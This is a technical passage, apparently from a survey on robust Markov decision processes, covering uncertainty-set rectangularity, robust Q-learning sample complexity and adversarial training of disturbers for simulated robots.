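Goyal and Grand-Clément show that any uncertainty set can take this form if the factors can depend on one another. The restriction is that the disturber must choose each factor separately, from its own set W_i. A set that meets this requirement is r-rectangular, where r is the number of factors. Every SA-rectangular set is r-rectangular, with one factor for each state-action pair, but some S-rectangular sets are not r-rectangular.

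If rewards don't depend on the next state, r-rectangular problems are as easy as SA-rectangular ones. For a given value function v, the disturber picks the w_i in each W_i with the lowest average next-state value. Because no weight is negative, these factors are the worst for every state-action pair at once. The robust Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ u_i(s,a) min over w in W_i of w·v ].

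A sweep solves one inner problem per factor instead of one per pair, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state.

By the same argument, the disturber gains nothing from choosing factors separately at each pair, because a single choice is the worst for every pair. Grand-Clément proves that an r-rectangular set therefore has the same robust value as its SA-rectangular extension. The links between states make the calculation faster but do not themselves make the guarantee less pessimistic. However, if 100 pairs share five factors, the designer can pool data across pairs to estimate the factors, which may justify smaller sets W_i and so a less pessimistic guarantee.

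The equality can fail when rewards depend on the next state. Suppose a gust blows left with probability 0.5 + t at both of the drone's gaps, and the next state records only the direction of the gust. The drone needs a left gust to clear the first gap and a right gust to clear the second. A single factor, the distribution over left and right, governs both gaps, so the set is r-rectangular with r = 1. Its guarantee is 1.0, while its extension guarantees only 0.2. Adding separate states for clearing each gap would make the rewards independent of the next state, but the two gaps would then lead to different states and need separate factors, so their gust probabilities would no longer be linked.

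When rewards depend on the next state, even evaluating a policy is NP-hard with a single factor. Grand-Clément's proof uses cliques, which are sets of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. The disturber chooses a distribution p over the vertices, and at every step the process jumps to a vertex drawn from p, regardless of its current vertex. The actor earns 0 if an edge joins the old vertex to the new one, and 1 otherwise, including when the process draws the same vertex again.

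The disturber does best to spread p evenly over a largest clique. If that clique has m vertices, the actor earns a reward only when the process draws the same vertex twice in a row, which has probability 1/m. A theorem by Motzkin and Straus confirms that no other p does better. The worst-case return therefore reveals the size of the largest clique, which is NP-hard to find. (Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding this proof.)

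Memory can also help in such problems, because the actor may learn about the factor. In another of Grand-Clément's one-factor examples, with γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33, while a policy that uses an early transition to guess the factor guarantees −2.66.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), combine the two approaches by making some states S-rectangular and linking the rest through factors. Grand-Clément shows that for this set, too, any stationary policy has the same robust value as under a rectangular extension, provided that rewards do not depend on the next state. He suggests that using rectangular sets directly may be easier.

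### One budget for the whole kernel

Kumar and colleagues keep the usual distance from the nominal kernel P₀ but limit it for the whole kernel at once:

U = { P : ‖P − P₀‖_p ≤ β, and every row of P sums to 1 }.

With p = 2, this is a ball. If the drone's disturber has just enough budget to lower the success probability by 0.4 at one of the ten gaps, its best attack is to lower it by 0.126 at each gap. The guarantee is then 3.7, compared with 1.0 for the product set.

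A shared budget assumes that the errors don't have a strong common cause. A wind that lowered the success probability by 0.4 at all ten gaps would need more than three times the budget, so this set would exclude it. In that wind, the true total would be 1.0, and the guarantee of 3.7 would be false.

To evaluate a policy, Kumar and colleagues divide the budget among the state-action pairs. Each division b lists a radius for every pair and so defines an SA-rectangular set, and the ball is the union of these sets over all possible divisions. For each one, the worst kernel is a rank-one perturbation, as before: it subtracts b(s,a)k(s') from the nominal probabilities, where k is positive for states that lose probability and negative for those that gain it. The robust return is then

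J − γ × max over b and k of [ (k·v)(d·b) / (1 + γ k·v_b) ].

Here J is the nominal return, v is the nominal value function, and d contains the discounted number of visits to each pair. The numerator multiplies the value lost per shift by how often the process visits the altered pairs. The denominator corrects for how the shift changes which pairs the process visits later. In it, v_b is the value function the policy would have if b were the reward.

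We can check this formula on the machine example. If the disturber raises the failure probability of fast running from 0.10 to 0.25, γ times the numerator is 37.4 and the denominator is 1.71. The loss is 21.9, which matches the drop from 52.6 to 30.8 up to rounding. The denominator exceeds 1 because a machine that has already broken can't break again.

The radius has to be small enough to keep every probability non-negative, so any zero in the nominal kernel causes the same trouble as in the SA-rectangular version. The problem's complexity is also less settled than the formula may suggest. Kumar and colleagues argue that the standard NP-hardness proof doesn't apply, because it needs many linear constraints and this set has a single limit on distance. That removes one proof of hardness but doesn't by itself supply a fast algorithm. They report that their policy evaluation method did much better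 than brute-force search in experiments.

To then find the best policy, Kumar and colleagues rely on an earlier claim that gradient methods reach the global optimum for every kind of uncertainty set. That claim later turned out to be false.

### Gradient methods for arbitrary sets

A gradient method improves a policy gradually and doesn't need a Bellman equation for the robust problem. It repeats three steps:

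1. Find the worst kernel for the current policy.
2. Calculate how the return under that kernel changes with each action probability. The slope for π(a|s) is the discounted number of visits to s times the value of taking a there.
3. Move the policy a little in the direction of higher return, then replace the result with the nearest valid policy.

The first step is NP-hard in general but easy for a short list of kernels. With a single kernel, the method finds the best policy if the process can start in any state, because every point where the method could stop is then a global optimum. Several papers claimed the same holds for the minimax objective with any closed uncertainty set.

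*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* disproves this with an example that has three states, two actions and two kernels. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Another has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to that policy raises its worst-case cost. If the method starts at this second policy and takes small enough steps, it stays close to it.

A simpler example shows how this can happen. A process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and γ = 0.9. In either state the actor can stop, for a reward of 0, or go. Under kernel A, going from state 1 gives a reward of −1.5 and leads to state 2, while going from state 2 gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. Kernel B is the same, but with the two states swapped.

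If the actor always goes, its return is ½(−1.5 + 0.9 + 1) = 0.2 under both kernels. If it always stops, the return is 0. But suppose it starts from always stopping and begins to go with a small probability z in both states. Its return is

½(−0.5z + 0.9z²),

which is negative until z exceeds 0.56. Going in only one state doesn't help either, because one of the kernels makes that state the costly one. An actor that always stops is therefore stuck at a local optimum. For either kernel alone there would be no trap, since the actor could improve by going in the state that earns 1.

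This trap requires the set to contain exactly two kernels. If the designer adds their mixtures, the disturber can choose an equal mixture, which makes always going worth −0.45 and stopping the best policy. Li and colleagues presented their gradient scheme as the first complete one that guarantees global optimality for non-rectangular sets. Any such guarantee that relies on convexity would need a separate check, because counterexamples with isolated kernels don't show whether it holds.

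*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* also identifies two conditions under which the method does find a nearly optimal policy, if the process can start in any state. One is that every policy has a single worst kernel, which some penalties on the disturber can ensure. The other is that every policy has a robust action-value function, meaning one worst-case value for each state-action pair. SA-rectangular sets meet the second condition, as do r-rectangular sets with the right kind of rewards, but dynamic programming already solves those problems. The question is still open for S-rectangular sets.

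### Why rectangularity is hard to avoid

These difficulties have a common source. Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed uncertainty set, the following statements are equivalent:

- The SA-rectangular form of the robust Bellman equation gives the correct optimal value for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution.
- For any scores attached to the transitions, some kernel in the set gives the lowest average score at every state-action pair at once.
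- The convex hull of the set, which contains all its kernels and their mixtures, is SA-rectangular.

The drone's wind fails the second condition. If clearing a gap scores 1 and missing it scores 0, the score at the first gap is lowest when t = −0.4, and the score at the second is lowest when t = 0.4.

We can show that the first statement implies the second by setting γ = 0, so that only one step counts. Let the reward be the score minus a constant for each state-action pair, chosen so that the pair's lowest possible average reward is 0. The robust Bellman equation then gives every state a value of 0. Suppose the starting state and the actor's action are random, with every state and action having positive probability. No pair can have a negative average reward, so the expected return is at least 0 under every kernel. If the equation is correct, no policy can guarantee more than 0, so some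 kernel must give this policy exactly 0. That kernel must give an average reward of 0 at every pair, so it is the worst kernel for all pairs at once.

The third statement follows by contradiction. Suppose some product of the allowed distributions lay outside the convex hull. A hyperplane would then separate it from the hull, and a normal vector of that hyperplane would give scores for which the product has a lower total than any kernel in the set. Choosing separately at each pair would therefore give a lower total than any single kernel could, which contradicts the second statement.

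Similar reasoning gives the result for S-rectangular sets mentioned earlier. Grand-Clément also shows that giving up the Bellman equation wouldn't help a designer who wants a uniformly optimal policy, one that is best from every starting state. A closed, convex set that guarantees such a policy for all rewards and discount factors must be S-rectangular, and if the policy can always be deterministic, the set must also be SA-rectangular. Both results assume at least two states and two actions. He credits the original work on minimality to two papers from 2026, one of them the published version of Grand-Clément, Si and Wang's paper.

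The alternatives therefore have to change the problem, restrict the rewards or give up some of these properties:

| Alternative | What still works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Limited deviations, visible to the actor | Dynamic programming on k + 1 copies of the states | Policies that depend only on the original state, and an actor that needs to see only states and actions |
| Limited deviations, fixed in advance | A less pessimistic guarantee | An efficient algorithm, unless only the rewards are uncertain |
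| k-rectangular | Dynamic programming on up to k times as many states | The same as for visible deviations, and also tasks without a fixed end |
| r-rectangular, rewards independent of the next state | Dynamic programming and a deterministic, uniformly optimal policy | Any improvement on the guarantee of its SA-rectangular extension |
| r-rectangular, other rewards | A guarantee that can be higher than the extension's | Efficient evaluation, the Bellman equation and the optimality of stationary policies |
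| One distance budget for the whole kernel | A formula for evaluating a policy | The Bellman equation, uniformly optimal policies for some rewards, and a proven way to find the best policy |
| Arbitrary set with a gradient method | Step-by-step improvement, if the worst kernel is easy to find | The same as for a single budget, and in general an efficient way to evaluate a policy |

The theorems require good behaviour for all rewards, so an uncertainty set that links state-action pairs may still work for particular rewards. A designer who knows the rewards can look for cases like the bearing example, where every state-action pair has the same worst condition. The links cause no problems in such cases, but they don't raise the guarantee either.

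Another approach treats the unknown kernel as random instead of chosen by a disturber. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, evaluate a policy by applying a risk measure to its return under a random kernel. Among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of that return, they identify exactly which ones are compatible with dynamic programming.

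## How can a robust policy be learned from samples?

Robust value iteration requires the nominal distribution at every state-action pair. A learner with a simulator or a running machine often has only samples, each recording a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r and the next state s'. It can use these samples to estimate the kernel or to learn values directly without one (model-free learning). Either way, the samples come from the nominal kernel, while the robust update requires an average under the worst kernel in the uncertainty set.

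### Why one sample is not enough

Q-learning is the best-known model-free method. It stores an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Each sample moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γv(s') ], where v(s') = max over a' of Q(s',a').

A single target may be far off, but the targets are right on average, so the errors cancel over many updates.

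*Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows that solving the inner problem around a single sample doesn't produce a robust policy for a family of uncertainty sets that includes chi-square and Kullback-Leibler. A nominal distribution built from one sample gives s' a probability of 1, and with these sets the disturber can't change a certain outcome. The target is then the ordinary one, so the learner ends up with the non-robust policy however large the radius is.

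Larger batches reduce the error without removing it. Take the earlier action that leads to states worth 0, 50 and 100 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, whose worst-case average is 64.4 for a chi-square radius of 0.1. If the learner estimates the distribution from n samples and then solves the inner problem, it gets on average:

| Samples | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 10.6 |
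| 2 | 69.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 66.9 | 2.5 |

The learner overestimates its guarantee on average because the worst-case average is a convex function of the nominal distribution. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function at a noisy estimate is at least its value at the true distribution. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) proves that, for small enough radii, this error is at most proportional to 1/n.

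With a total variation set, using one sample gives a different wrong answer. The disturber moves a share ρ of the probability from s' to the worst state, so the target averages to (1 − ρ)P₀·v + ρ min v, which is the worst case for a contamination set with R = ρ. In the example, this average is 67.5, but the correct value for total variation is 65.

### Robust Q-learning with a contamination set

If the set really is a contamination set, this one-sample target is exactly right, because the worst-case average is linear in the nominal distribution. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, built robust Q-learning on this fact. Their paper minimises costs; with rewards, the update is

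Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α ( r + γ[ (1 − R) v(s') + R min v ] ).

Suppose the machine is running fast, R is 0.1 and the current estimate for the working state is 30. If the machine survives the step, the target is 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 30 = 34.3. If it breaks, the target is 10. The machine survives nine times out of ten, so the average target is 31.9. The robust Bellman operator gives the same value when computed directly from the nominal kernel.

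The algorithm stores one number per state-action pair and no transition kernel. Wang and Zou prove that it converges to the optimal robust values if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Recent work, including *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still starts from this algorithm's update.

When R is the same everywhere, the robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy for the discount factor γ(1 − R), as shown earlier, so ordinary Q-learning with that discount factor would find the same policy. Wang and Zou's experiments therefore effectively compare two discount factors. They trained on versions of standard test problems in which the process sometimes jumped to a random state, then tested without the jumps. The robust learner earned more reward, but the guarantee doesn't explain this result, because every kernel in the uncertainty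 set keeps at least a fraction 1 − R of the random jumps, and the test environment had none.

### Removing the bias for other sets

A technique called multilevel Monte Carlo corrects the bias by estimating how much the answer changes each time the batch doubles. As Liang and colleagues describe it, one update works as follows:

1. Take one sample and use v(s') as a first estimate.
2. Draw a random level N = 0, 1, 2, …, with probability p_N = g(1 − g)^N, for some fixed g between 0 and 1.
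3. Draw 2^(N+1) samples. Solve the inner problem for the whole batch and for each half, and subtract the average of the two halves from the result for the whole.
4. Divide this difference by p_N and add it to the first estimate.

In the example, the difference averages 69.8 − 75.0 = −5.2 at level 0 and 66.9 − 69.8 = −2.9 at level 1. Dividing by p_N compensates for how rarely the learner draws each level, so on average the corrections add up to the full change from 75 to 64.4.

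The average number of samples in step 3 is finite only if g exceeds ½. At g = 0.6 it is 6. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) reports that the first version of the method, from 2022, needed infinitely many samples per update on average, and offers a version that needs a constant number. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* instead caps N, which rules out enormous batches but leaves a small bias that shrinks as the cap rises.

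All these versions need a simulator that can repeat the same state and action many times. A robot learning from a single run can't do that, so Liang and colleagues use the dual of the inner problem. For the chi-square example it is

max over t of [ t − √( 1.1 × E[(t − v(s'))²] ) ],

where only outcomes below t count towards the average E. The best t is about 181, and the result is again 64.4. One sample gives an unbiased estimate of E for a fixed t, but the square root of a noisy estimate is biased. The learner therefore keeps running estimates of the averages it needs and of t for each state-action pair, and adjusts them faster than it adjusts Q. By the time Q has moved noticeably, the other estimates have settled. Liang and colleagues prove that the method converges eventually, though not how many samples this takes.

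### When robustness makes learning cheaper or dearer

With a generative model, meaning a simulator that can sample from any chosen state-action pair, the learner can simply estimate the whole kernel and run robust value iteration on it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many samples this takes for SA-rectangular sets. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the aim is a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best in every state. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and for small enough ε, the total number of samples for S states and A actions is:

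- **Ordinary learning:** SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²).
- **Total variation:** SA / ((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, ρ} ε²). No algorithm can do better, for almost every radius.
- **Chi-square:** SA(1 + ρ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) is enough. The number that any algorithm must use is SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) for ρ below (1 − γ)/4, and ρSA / (min{1, (1 − γ)⁴(1 + ρ)⁴} ε²) for larger radii.

For γ = 0.99, the formulas give the following orders of magnitude:

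| Problem | Radius | Samples, in units of SA/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 1 million |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1 million |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 20,000 |
| Chi-square | 1 | 100 million |
| Chi-square | 100 | Between 100 and 10 billion |

Robust learning under total variation never needs more samples than ordinary learning, and it needs fewer once the radius ρ exceeds 1 − γ. Under chi-square with a radius near 1, it needs 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning. At a radius of 100, the upper and lower bounds are too far apart to tell which kind of learning needs more. The lower bound exceeds the number of samples ordinary learning needs again only when ρ is above about 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million for γ = 0.99.

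The saving under total variation comes from the range of the value function. Let M be its highest value and m its lowest. The disturber can always send a share ρ of the probability to the worst state, so M is at most 1 + γ[(1 − ρ)M + ρm]. The lowest value m is at least γm, because no reward is negative and no next state is worth less than m. Subtracting gives

M − m ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ρ)).

For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1 the range is at most 9.2, whereas in an ordinary problem it can reach 100. Shi and colleagues prove a slightly looser version of this bound and show that the sampling error in the return grows with the square root of the range. The number of samples needed is therefore proportional to range / ((1 − γ)²ε²). Substituting 1/(1 − γ) for the range gives the formula for ordinary learning, and substituting 1/ρ gives the one for total variation. The learner needs less data because the disturber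 makes the return depend less on which state the process is in.

Chi-square sets have the opposite effect because they magnify small probabilities. Suppose a working machine earns 1 per step, a broken one earns nothing, and γ = 0.99. Here is how the value of the working machine changes if the estimated failure probability is 0.0002 when the true one is 0.0001:

| Criterion | True value | Estimated value | Error |
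|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal kernel | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.0 |
| Total variation, 0.1 | 9.17 | 9.16 | 0.01 |
| Chi-square, 1 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 8.7 |

The total variation disturber adds 0.1 to the estimated failure probability, whatever the estimate is. The chi-square disturber adds roughly the square root of the estimate, which turns 0.0001 into 0.0101 and 0.0002 into 0.0143. Against the chi-square disturber, the learner therefore has to estimate the probability of a very rare event precisely, which takes a lot of data.

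### States that the samples never reach

A generative model lets the learner sample every state-action pair equally often. For a fixed dataset, Shi and colleagues replace SA in the upper bounds with 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the share of the data that comes from the rarest pair. Wang and Zou's bound for robust Q-learning, which learns from a single run of an exploratory policy, has the same dependence:

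1 / (μ_min(1 − γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix / (μ_min(1 − γ)).

Here μ_min is the long-run share of steps spent at the rarest pair, and t_mix measures how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. If the policy visits 1,000 pairs equally often, 1/μ_min is 1,000, but if it visits one pair only once in a million steps, 1/μ_min is a million. Wang and Zou note that this bound matches a known bound for ordinary Q-learning up to a constant.

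If the training environment never reaches some state, μ_min is zero and neither bound gives any guarantee. This is a particular problem for robust learning, because the disturber may be able to reach states that the nominal kernel avoids. Li, Ren and colleagues tested this on their small example with a bad state that the simulator never enters. They gave each method 20,000 interactions and tried six sizes of allowed change. Two online methods, robust versions of Q-learning and the related method SARSA, did badly when the allowed change was large, because their samples never included the bad state and they couldn't estimate its value. The method that could start the simulator in any state found the robust policy every time.

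Li, Ren and colleagues prove that their method needs on the order of (1 + λ)²S²AH⁴/ε² samples for tasks of H steps, where λ limits how fast the allowed changes can vary with the estimated kernel. The sample count grows with S² instead of S, but the result covers many kinds of uncertainty set. The method also assumes that a solver is available for the game on the estimated kernel, and such a solver may not be practical if the set is coupled.

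### Robust policy gradients

The gradient methods described earlier follow the gradient of the return under the worst kernel for the current policy, holding that kernel fixed. By Danskin's theorem, this is also the gradient of the worst-case return, provided only one kernel minimises the return.

The slope depends on the action values and the discounted visits under that kernel. Kumar and colleagues show that the learner can estimate both using samples from the nominal distribution, for uncertainty sets that limit the L_p distance from that distribution.

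The values are the easier part to learn, because for a small enough radius β the disturber only subtracts the penalty βκ(v), which doesn't depend on the nominal probabilities. So the target r + γ[v(s') − βκ(v)] computed from one sample is right on average, as is the target for contamination.

For the visits, Kumar and colleagues use their result that the worst kernel subtracts b(s,a)k(s') from the nominal probabilities. Write b for the average of b(s,a) over the policy's actions in each state. The discounted visits under the worst kernel are then

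d = d₀ − [ γ(d₀·b) / (1 + γ d_k·b) ] d_k.

Here d₀ contains the nominal visits from the real starting state, and d_k contains the nominal visits from a "start" that gives each state s the weight k(s). Some of these weights are negative, so the learner has to run the simulator from different states and combine the results.

If the disturber can raise the failure probability from 0.10 to 0.25 for the machine under constant fast running, then b is 0.15 in the working state, and k is 1 for the working state and −1 for the failed one. Under the nominal kernel, a machine that starts in the working state makes 5.26 discounted visits to it, and one that starts in the failed state makes none. The fraction in the formula is 0.415, so the worst-case number of visits is 5.26 − 0.415 × 5.26 = 3.08. At 10 per visit, this gives the worst-case value of 30.8 found at the start, using no samples from the worst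 kernel.

### Continuous state spaces

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a table cannot list every state. Instead, the learner usually describes each state by a few numbers called features and approximates the state's value by a weighted sum of them. The learner then alternates between applying the Bellman operator and finding the weights that best fit the result.

This can diverge in robust problems even when every reward, and therefore every true value, is zero. Suppose there are two states with a single feature, equal to 1 in the first and 2 in the second, so their estimated values are θ and 2θ. From either state, the nominal kernel moves to the second with probability 0.1, the disturber can raise this to 0.4, and γ = 0.9. If θ is slightly negative, the second state has the lower estimated value and the disturber steers towards it, which makes the target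 0.9 × 1.4θ = 1.26θ in both states. A least-squares fit to states drawn from the nominal kernel then gives a new θ of 1.07 times the old one, so the estimate grows in magnitude without limit. Under the nominal kernel the factor would be 0.84, and θ would shrink to 0.

The mismatch between the two kernels causes the divergence. The fit gives the second state little weight because the samples rarely visit it, while the target gives it much more. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* reports an earlier result that divergence cannot occur if no kernel in the set raises a nominal probability by a factor of 1/γ or more. In the example, this means a nominal probability of 0.1 must stay below 0.111. With γ = 0.99, probabilities could rise by only about 1 per cent.

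Wang and Zou evaluate a given policy under contamination sets without divergence. They use gradient descent to reduce the error with which the approximate values satisfy the robust Bellman equation, and they replace the minimum over states with a smooth approximation so that the gradient exists. The method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, but this point may not be the best fit because the error measure isn't convex. The smooth minimum also requires a sum over all states, which is impossible when there are infinitely many.

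*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (by Li, Hu, Kuhn and Li) takes a different route with its sets built from mixtures of K kernels. The learner has a simulator for each kernel, such as one for each pattern of wind that a drone might meet. In every state, the disturber chooses the probability w(k|s) of using simulator k. To evaluate a policy, the algorithm repeats three steps:

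1. Hold both players' rules fixed, run the simulators accordingly, and estimate the value of each combination of state, action and simulator.
2. For each simulator k, average these values over the policy's actions. This gives the actor's expected return if the disturber picks k in that state.
3. Shift w(k|s) towards the simulators with the lowest totals over all rounds so far.

The final estimate is a weighted average over the rounds. Step 1 contains no minimum, and its samples come from the kernel that it evaluates, so it avoids the mismatch that causes the divergence. The algorithm also doesn't need to store w for every state, because it can compute the probabilities whenever the process reaches a new state.

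A second algorithm uses these evaluations to improve the policy. Li, Hu, Kuhn and Li show that both tasks take on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a better dependence on ε, because ordinary learning is the special case in which all K kernels are the same.

The theorem assumes that, under the players' rules, the process settles quickly into a stable long-run pattern, and that no feature is redundant in the states it then visits. It doesn't require visits to every state, which would be impossible here, so the learner must use the features to generalize from the visited states to the rest. Any systematic error in step 1, including error from poor features, can grow by a factor of 4/(1 − γ) in the guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and values between 0 and 100, a systematic error of 0.1 means that the theorem's error bound is at least 40.

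## What happens when the disturber is itself a trained neural network?

A walking robot's state contains many continuous numbers, and there is usually no formula for the worst next-state distribution. Researchers often replace the inner problem with a second learner. One neural network (a function with thousands of adjustable weights) chooses the actor's actions, and another chooses the disturbances. Morimoto and Doya's actor-disturber-critic already worked this way on a pendulum, and larger networks made much harder tasks feasible. But the actor trains against the worst disturbance that the second network has found so far, which may be much less harmful than the worst one allowed.

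### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

The best-known version is robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train simulated robots with up to six motorised joints. At every step, both players see the state and act at the same time. The actor receives the reward r and the disturber receives −r. Training goes as follows:

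1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Run the simulator with both players and use the results to improve the actor. Repeat this for a set number of rounds without changing the disturber.
3. Improve the disturber in the same way without changing the actor.
4. Return to step 2.

Pinto and colleagues kept training the disturber because an actor that always faces the same one can learn to cope only with its particular pushes.

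The designer decides where the disturber may push. The table gives these places for each robot, with the score of the best of 50 policies from each kind of training when nothing disturbs the robot:

| Robot | Where the disturber pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | Centre of the pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
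| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL did 7 to 8 per cent better than ordinary training on the half-cheetah and the walker, even when tested without disturbances. No robust policy can beat the optimal policy under the nominal kernel, so ordinary training must have failed to find the optimal policy for these two robots. The disturber's pushes apparently helped RARL find a better policy, which is a different benefit from robustness.

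Pinto and colleagues then tested the policies with masses and friction coefficients that differed from those used in training. The training masses were 4.89 for the pendulum, 6.36 for the half-cheetah's torso and 3.53 for the torsos of the hopper and the walker. They report the results only as graphs. When the friction changed, policies from ordinary training lost much of their reward, and the RARL policies lost less. In tests that varied both mass and friction on the hopper and the half-cheetah, the RARL policies earned more reward than the ordinary ones for most combinations.

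The trained disturber also behaved sensibly. When the cart stood still and the pendulum leaned to one side, the disturber pushed the pendulum further that way. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pendulum, the disturber pushed the pendulum in the direction of travel. The cart then had to go faster to keep the pendulum up, and could run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

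### Which kernels the force limits allow

Suppose the actor pushes a 1 kg block with a force u of up to 10 newtons, and the disturber adds a force w of up to 2 newtons. The block accelerates at u + w. A heavier block of m kilograms would accelerate at u/m, which is the same as

w = −(1 − 1/m)u.

At full push, this stays within 2 newtons as long as m is at most 1.25, so the force limit covers blocks of up to 1.25 kg. It also covers sliding friction on the original block with a coefficient of up to about 0.2, but not the heaviest block and the highest friction together. Pinto and colleagues don't give numerical force limits, so readers can't do this calculation for the robots in their paper.

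The disturber's input includes the state but not the action, so its uncertainty set is S-rectangular. This limits the disturber because the force that imitates a heavier block depends on the action u. If the actor's policy is deterministic, the disturber can learn which u goes with each state and oppose it exactly, but if the policy randomises, the disturber can only oppose the average push.

In another respect, the set is larger than a range of masses and friction coefficients, because the disturber can push differently in every state. It can make the block seem heavy in one place and slippery in another.

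The hopper's disturber pushes only on the foot, while the test changed the mass of the torso. Extra weight on the torso loads the joints differently from a push on the foot, so the uncertainty set generally does not contain the test kernels. The same is true of the walker. Better performance with a heavier torso is therefore evidence that the training generalises, but the minimax guarantee doesn't explain it.

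### Disturbing the commands or the simulator

In action-robust training, which Tessler, Efroni and Mannor introduced in 2019, the disturber acts through the robot's own motors. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes two versions, both with a parameter α between 0 and 1. In the replacement version, with probability α, the motors execute the disturber's command instead of the actor's. In the mixing version, they always execute (1 − α)a + αw, where a is the actor's command and w is the disturber's. If commands range from −3 to 3 and α is 0.1, the mixed command lies within 0.3 of 0.9a.

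The replacement version allows the kernels

(1 − α)P₀(s'|s,a) + α Σ q(b|s)P₀(s'|s,b),

where q(b|s) is the probability that the disturber picks command b. They form part of the contamination set with R = α. The second term doesn't depend on a, so the worst replacement is the same whatever the actor chose, and a disturber that saw the action first would be no stronger. Neither version can represent an effect that the motors could not produce, such as a sideways gust on a robot that only moves forwards.

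*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) lets the disturber choose the simulator's physical parameters, such as the mass of a pole, from stated intervals. The parameters stay fixed for a whole run. Fixed parameters describe a robot of uncertain weight much better than a force that changes at every step, but they couple all the states, so the robust Bellman equation does not apply.

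Their method, M2TD3, gives the critic the parameters as an extra input, so the critic estimates the return for any fixed parameters and its update needs no minimum over them. The algorithm keeps five candidates for the worst parameters. Each update improves the actor against the candidate with the lowest estimated return and moves that candidate towards an even lower return. If a candidate comes too close to another, or is rarely the worst, the algorithm replaces it with a random one.

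When both ends of an interval are dangerous, an actor trained with a single candidate can become robust only at the end where that candidate is. On the pendulum, the worst-case score was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with domain randomisation on 19 tasks, using ten training runs per task and method. They divided every parameter's interval into ten values, measured the average return for every combination, and took the lowest as the worst case. Here are five of the tasks:

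| Task | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, domain randomisation | Average, M2TD3 | Average, domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Ant | 3,840 | 3,510 | 4,510 | 5,250 |
| Walker | 2,830 | 2,190 | 3,700 | 3,590 |
| Half-cheetah, wide interval | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| Half-cheetah, narrow interval | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |

M2TD3 had the better worst case on 13 of the 19 tasks, and domain randomisation had the better average on 13. These results are roughly what we would expect from the two methods' objectives, but the result in the last row of the table is not. If domain randomisation has the better worst case, M2TD3 has not found the minimax policy. Tanabe and colleagues also attribute the result to imperfect optimisation.

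They also tested M3DDPG, in which the disturber can choose new parameters at every step. A version of their method with the same learning algorithm had better worst-case performance than M3DDPG on 17 of the 19 tasks. This fits the theory for coupled sets, because the actor in M3DDPG is trained for conditions that never occur in the test.

### Why the players may miss the minimax solution

A trained disturber plays one member of the uncertainty set. The return against it is therefore an upper bound on the robust value, and a weak disturber makes a policy look safer than it is. Suppose the machine's disturber has learned to raise the failure probability of fast running only to 0.15, although the uncertainty set allows 0.25. Fast running then appears worth 42.6, more than the 39.0 that slow running guarantees. So the actor chooses fast running, whose true worst case is 30.8.

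Better training of each player doesn't necessarily help, because their policies may never converge. The courier, for example, chooses between two roads, exactly one of which is open. If the disturber leaves road 1 open, the courier's best reply is always to take road 1. The disturber's best reply is then to close it, so the courier switches to road 2, and the cycle repeats. With full optimisation in every round, RARL's loop would alternate between two policies that each guarantee 0, and never reach the coin toss that guarantees ½.

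Small simultaneous steps fail here in a different way. Suppose the courier takes road 1 with probability x and the disturber opens it with probability p. The courier raises x whenever p is above ½, and the disturber lowers p whenever x is above ½, so the pair (x, p) circles the solution (½, ½). With a step size of 0.05, each step also moves the pair 0.5 per cent further from the solution, so the distance doubles about every 140 steps. The average of x over a full circle is close to ½, but researchers often keep the policy from the end of training, which could be anywhere on the circle.

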